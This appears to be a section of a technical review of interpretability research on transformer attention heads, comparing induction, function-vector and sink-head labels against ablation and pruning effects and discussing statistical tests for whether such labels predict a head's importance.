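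The ablations covered 1% to 20% of heads and 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads lowered it even more. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test, sparing induction heads that were also in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

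The ranking reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think the conflict with earlier work arose mainly because "in-context learning" referred to two abilities, and induction heads matter more for the one Olsson and colleagues measured.

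That resolves the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues better than the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy from examples. Model size can't explain the second disagreement either, since both of Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The main difference is that Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads that score highly for function vectors. The letter and word tasks may also depend more on matching than tasks such as giving opposites, for which a model can use what it already knows.

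Excluding heads with high function-vector scores from the induction group biases the comparison. A high score means that a head's output helps the model give right answers on few-shot tasks, so the remaining heads will tend to have small effects whatever mechanism the excluded heads use. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing ablations on others, but the tasks are of the same general kind. Their result shows that a high induction score alone is a poor guide to a head's importance for these tasks, though the excluded heads may still contribute through induction.

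The scores may be related because some heads change function during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt propose that induction is a simpler mechanism that some heads learn first and later replace. They also consider that these heads may be polysemantic and perform both functions, but find this harder to reconcile with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

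A pattern score can also miss heads that induction heads rely on. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies sequences in which the right continuation depends on a hidden context. It selects heads whose activity reveals that context and sets their outputs to zero. This reduced the model's accuracy much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, and it made the model's induction heads worse at learning where to attend.

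### Removing heads that attend to the first token

Removing a head labelled as a sink, by contrast, should do little harm. Sok and colleagues scored heads by their average attention to the first token and removed them one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing high-scoring heads hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The effect of removing low-scoring heads varied, and some removals lowered accuracy. A high score is thus fairly good evidence that a head is dispensable on this exam, but a low score doesn't show that it is important. The early layers of Llama are an exception, since removing high-scoring heads there sometimes lowered accuracy.

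Sok and colleagues define a sink head as one with a high score and almost no effect when removed, so sink heads are redundant by definition. Their pruning experiments are a fairer test of redundancy because the score alone determines which heads are removed. The researchers set those heads' outputs to zero without retraining and compared the results with Mag-SP, which removes parts with small weights, and Wanda-SP, which also considers the size of the inputs.

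The table gives accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice scores are averages over eight tests at a pruning ratio of 25%. The scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are for a pruning ratio of 12.5%. "Other" is the better of the two alternative methods.

| Model | Multiple choice, intact | Sink | Other | GSM8K, intact | Sink | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 | 62.4 | 46.4 | 39.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
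| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 86.1 | 31.7 | 18.8 |

The sink score outperforms both alternatives throughout, but Qwen3-4B still loses nearly two-thirds of its accuracy in mathematics, so the heads are redundant only for some tasks. They may do something that multiple-choice questions rarely require. Small errors could also add up over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step solutions correctly, but at 95% per step it completes only 36%.

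The sink score also did worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In Llama at a pruning ratio of 25%, perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55 with the sink score but only to 10.75 with Wanda-SP.

Sok and colleagues don't compare their selection with random heads. That comparison matters because models can often lose many heads with little harm, and because high sink scores are concentrated in deep layers, which may be easier to prune for other reasons. They do test depth alone for whole layers, by removing layers from the top down. Selecting layers by sink score does better than this on three models (58.9% against 43.9% on Gemma-3-4B) but worse on Llama (39.0% against 42.6%). Depth therefore doesn't explain the results in general, but settling the question for single heads would take a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

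### Sorting heads by their effects

*Causal Head Gating* sorts heads by their effect on a task rather than by their attention patterns. It learns a gate for each head, using ordinary next-token prediction on any dataset, and then classes the head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant for that task. The method requires no hypothesis about what a head does. Tests on Llama 3 models covered syntax, common sense and mathematics.

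These classes don't correspond to pattern labels. In GPT-2 small, heads 9.9 and 10.7 both attend to names, but on the sentences about Mary and John, 9.9 would count as facilitating and 10.7 as interfering. To test whether the two systems agree in practice, a researcher would need to count how many induction heads, sink heads and so on fall into each class, and compare the counts with those for other heads in the same layers.

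*Causal Head Gating* finds that a model contains several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A previous-token head could therefore facilitate the task in one set and be irrelevant in another.

### Measuring whether a label predicts an effect

The simplest overall measure is the rank correlation between heads' pattern scores and the harm done by removing them. For n heads without ties, it is

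$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between head i's rank on the score and its rank on the effect. If five heads rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the effect, the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

A rank correlation across all heads can badly understate how useful a label is. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and the ten with the highest induction scores are also the ten that matter most. If the two rankings of the other 990 heads are unrelated, ρ is only about 0.03. Yin and Steinhardt avoid relying on such a correlation because most heads score low on both of their measures. The correlation is better suited to sink scores, which vary widely across heads. Sok and colleagues plot these scores against the effects of removing single heads and call the relation strong, but give no coefficient.

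Counting errors is more informative when few heads have a label. A false positive is a labelled head whose removal does no more harm than removing comparable heads, as may be the case for head 5.1 in the sentences about Mary and John. A false negative is a head that matters for the labelled behaviour but lacks the label, such as head 0.10. Suppose a researcher labels ten heads and twelve heads matter. If six heads are in both groups, there are four false positives and six false negatives. Studies that remove only labelled and random heads can detect false positives but can't count false negatives, because they don't test the unlabelled heads individually.

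The comparison heads should come from the same layers as the labelled heads, since removing an early head often affects more of the model than removing a later one. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores and, for comparison, the same number of random heads from that layer. Because the cut-off is relative, it labels heads even in layers that contain no induction heads.

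The number of random draws limits what the comparison can establish. If the labelled heads were no different from randomly chosen ones, they would still do more harm than all R random sets with probability 1/(R + 1). Crosbie and Shutova drew three random sets, so this probability is 25% for a single task, and 19 sets would lower it to 5%. Their largest gaps, of more than 20 points, are unlikely to be luck, but differences of one or two points need more draws.

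Researchers also have to decide which heads may enter the control group. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* excludes any head with a decoding score above 55% from its controls, while the heads under test score above 85%. Leaving out the heads in between makes the contrast clearer, but the comparison can't show whether a head with a score of 70% is likely to matter.
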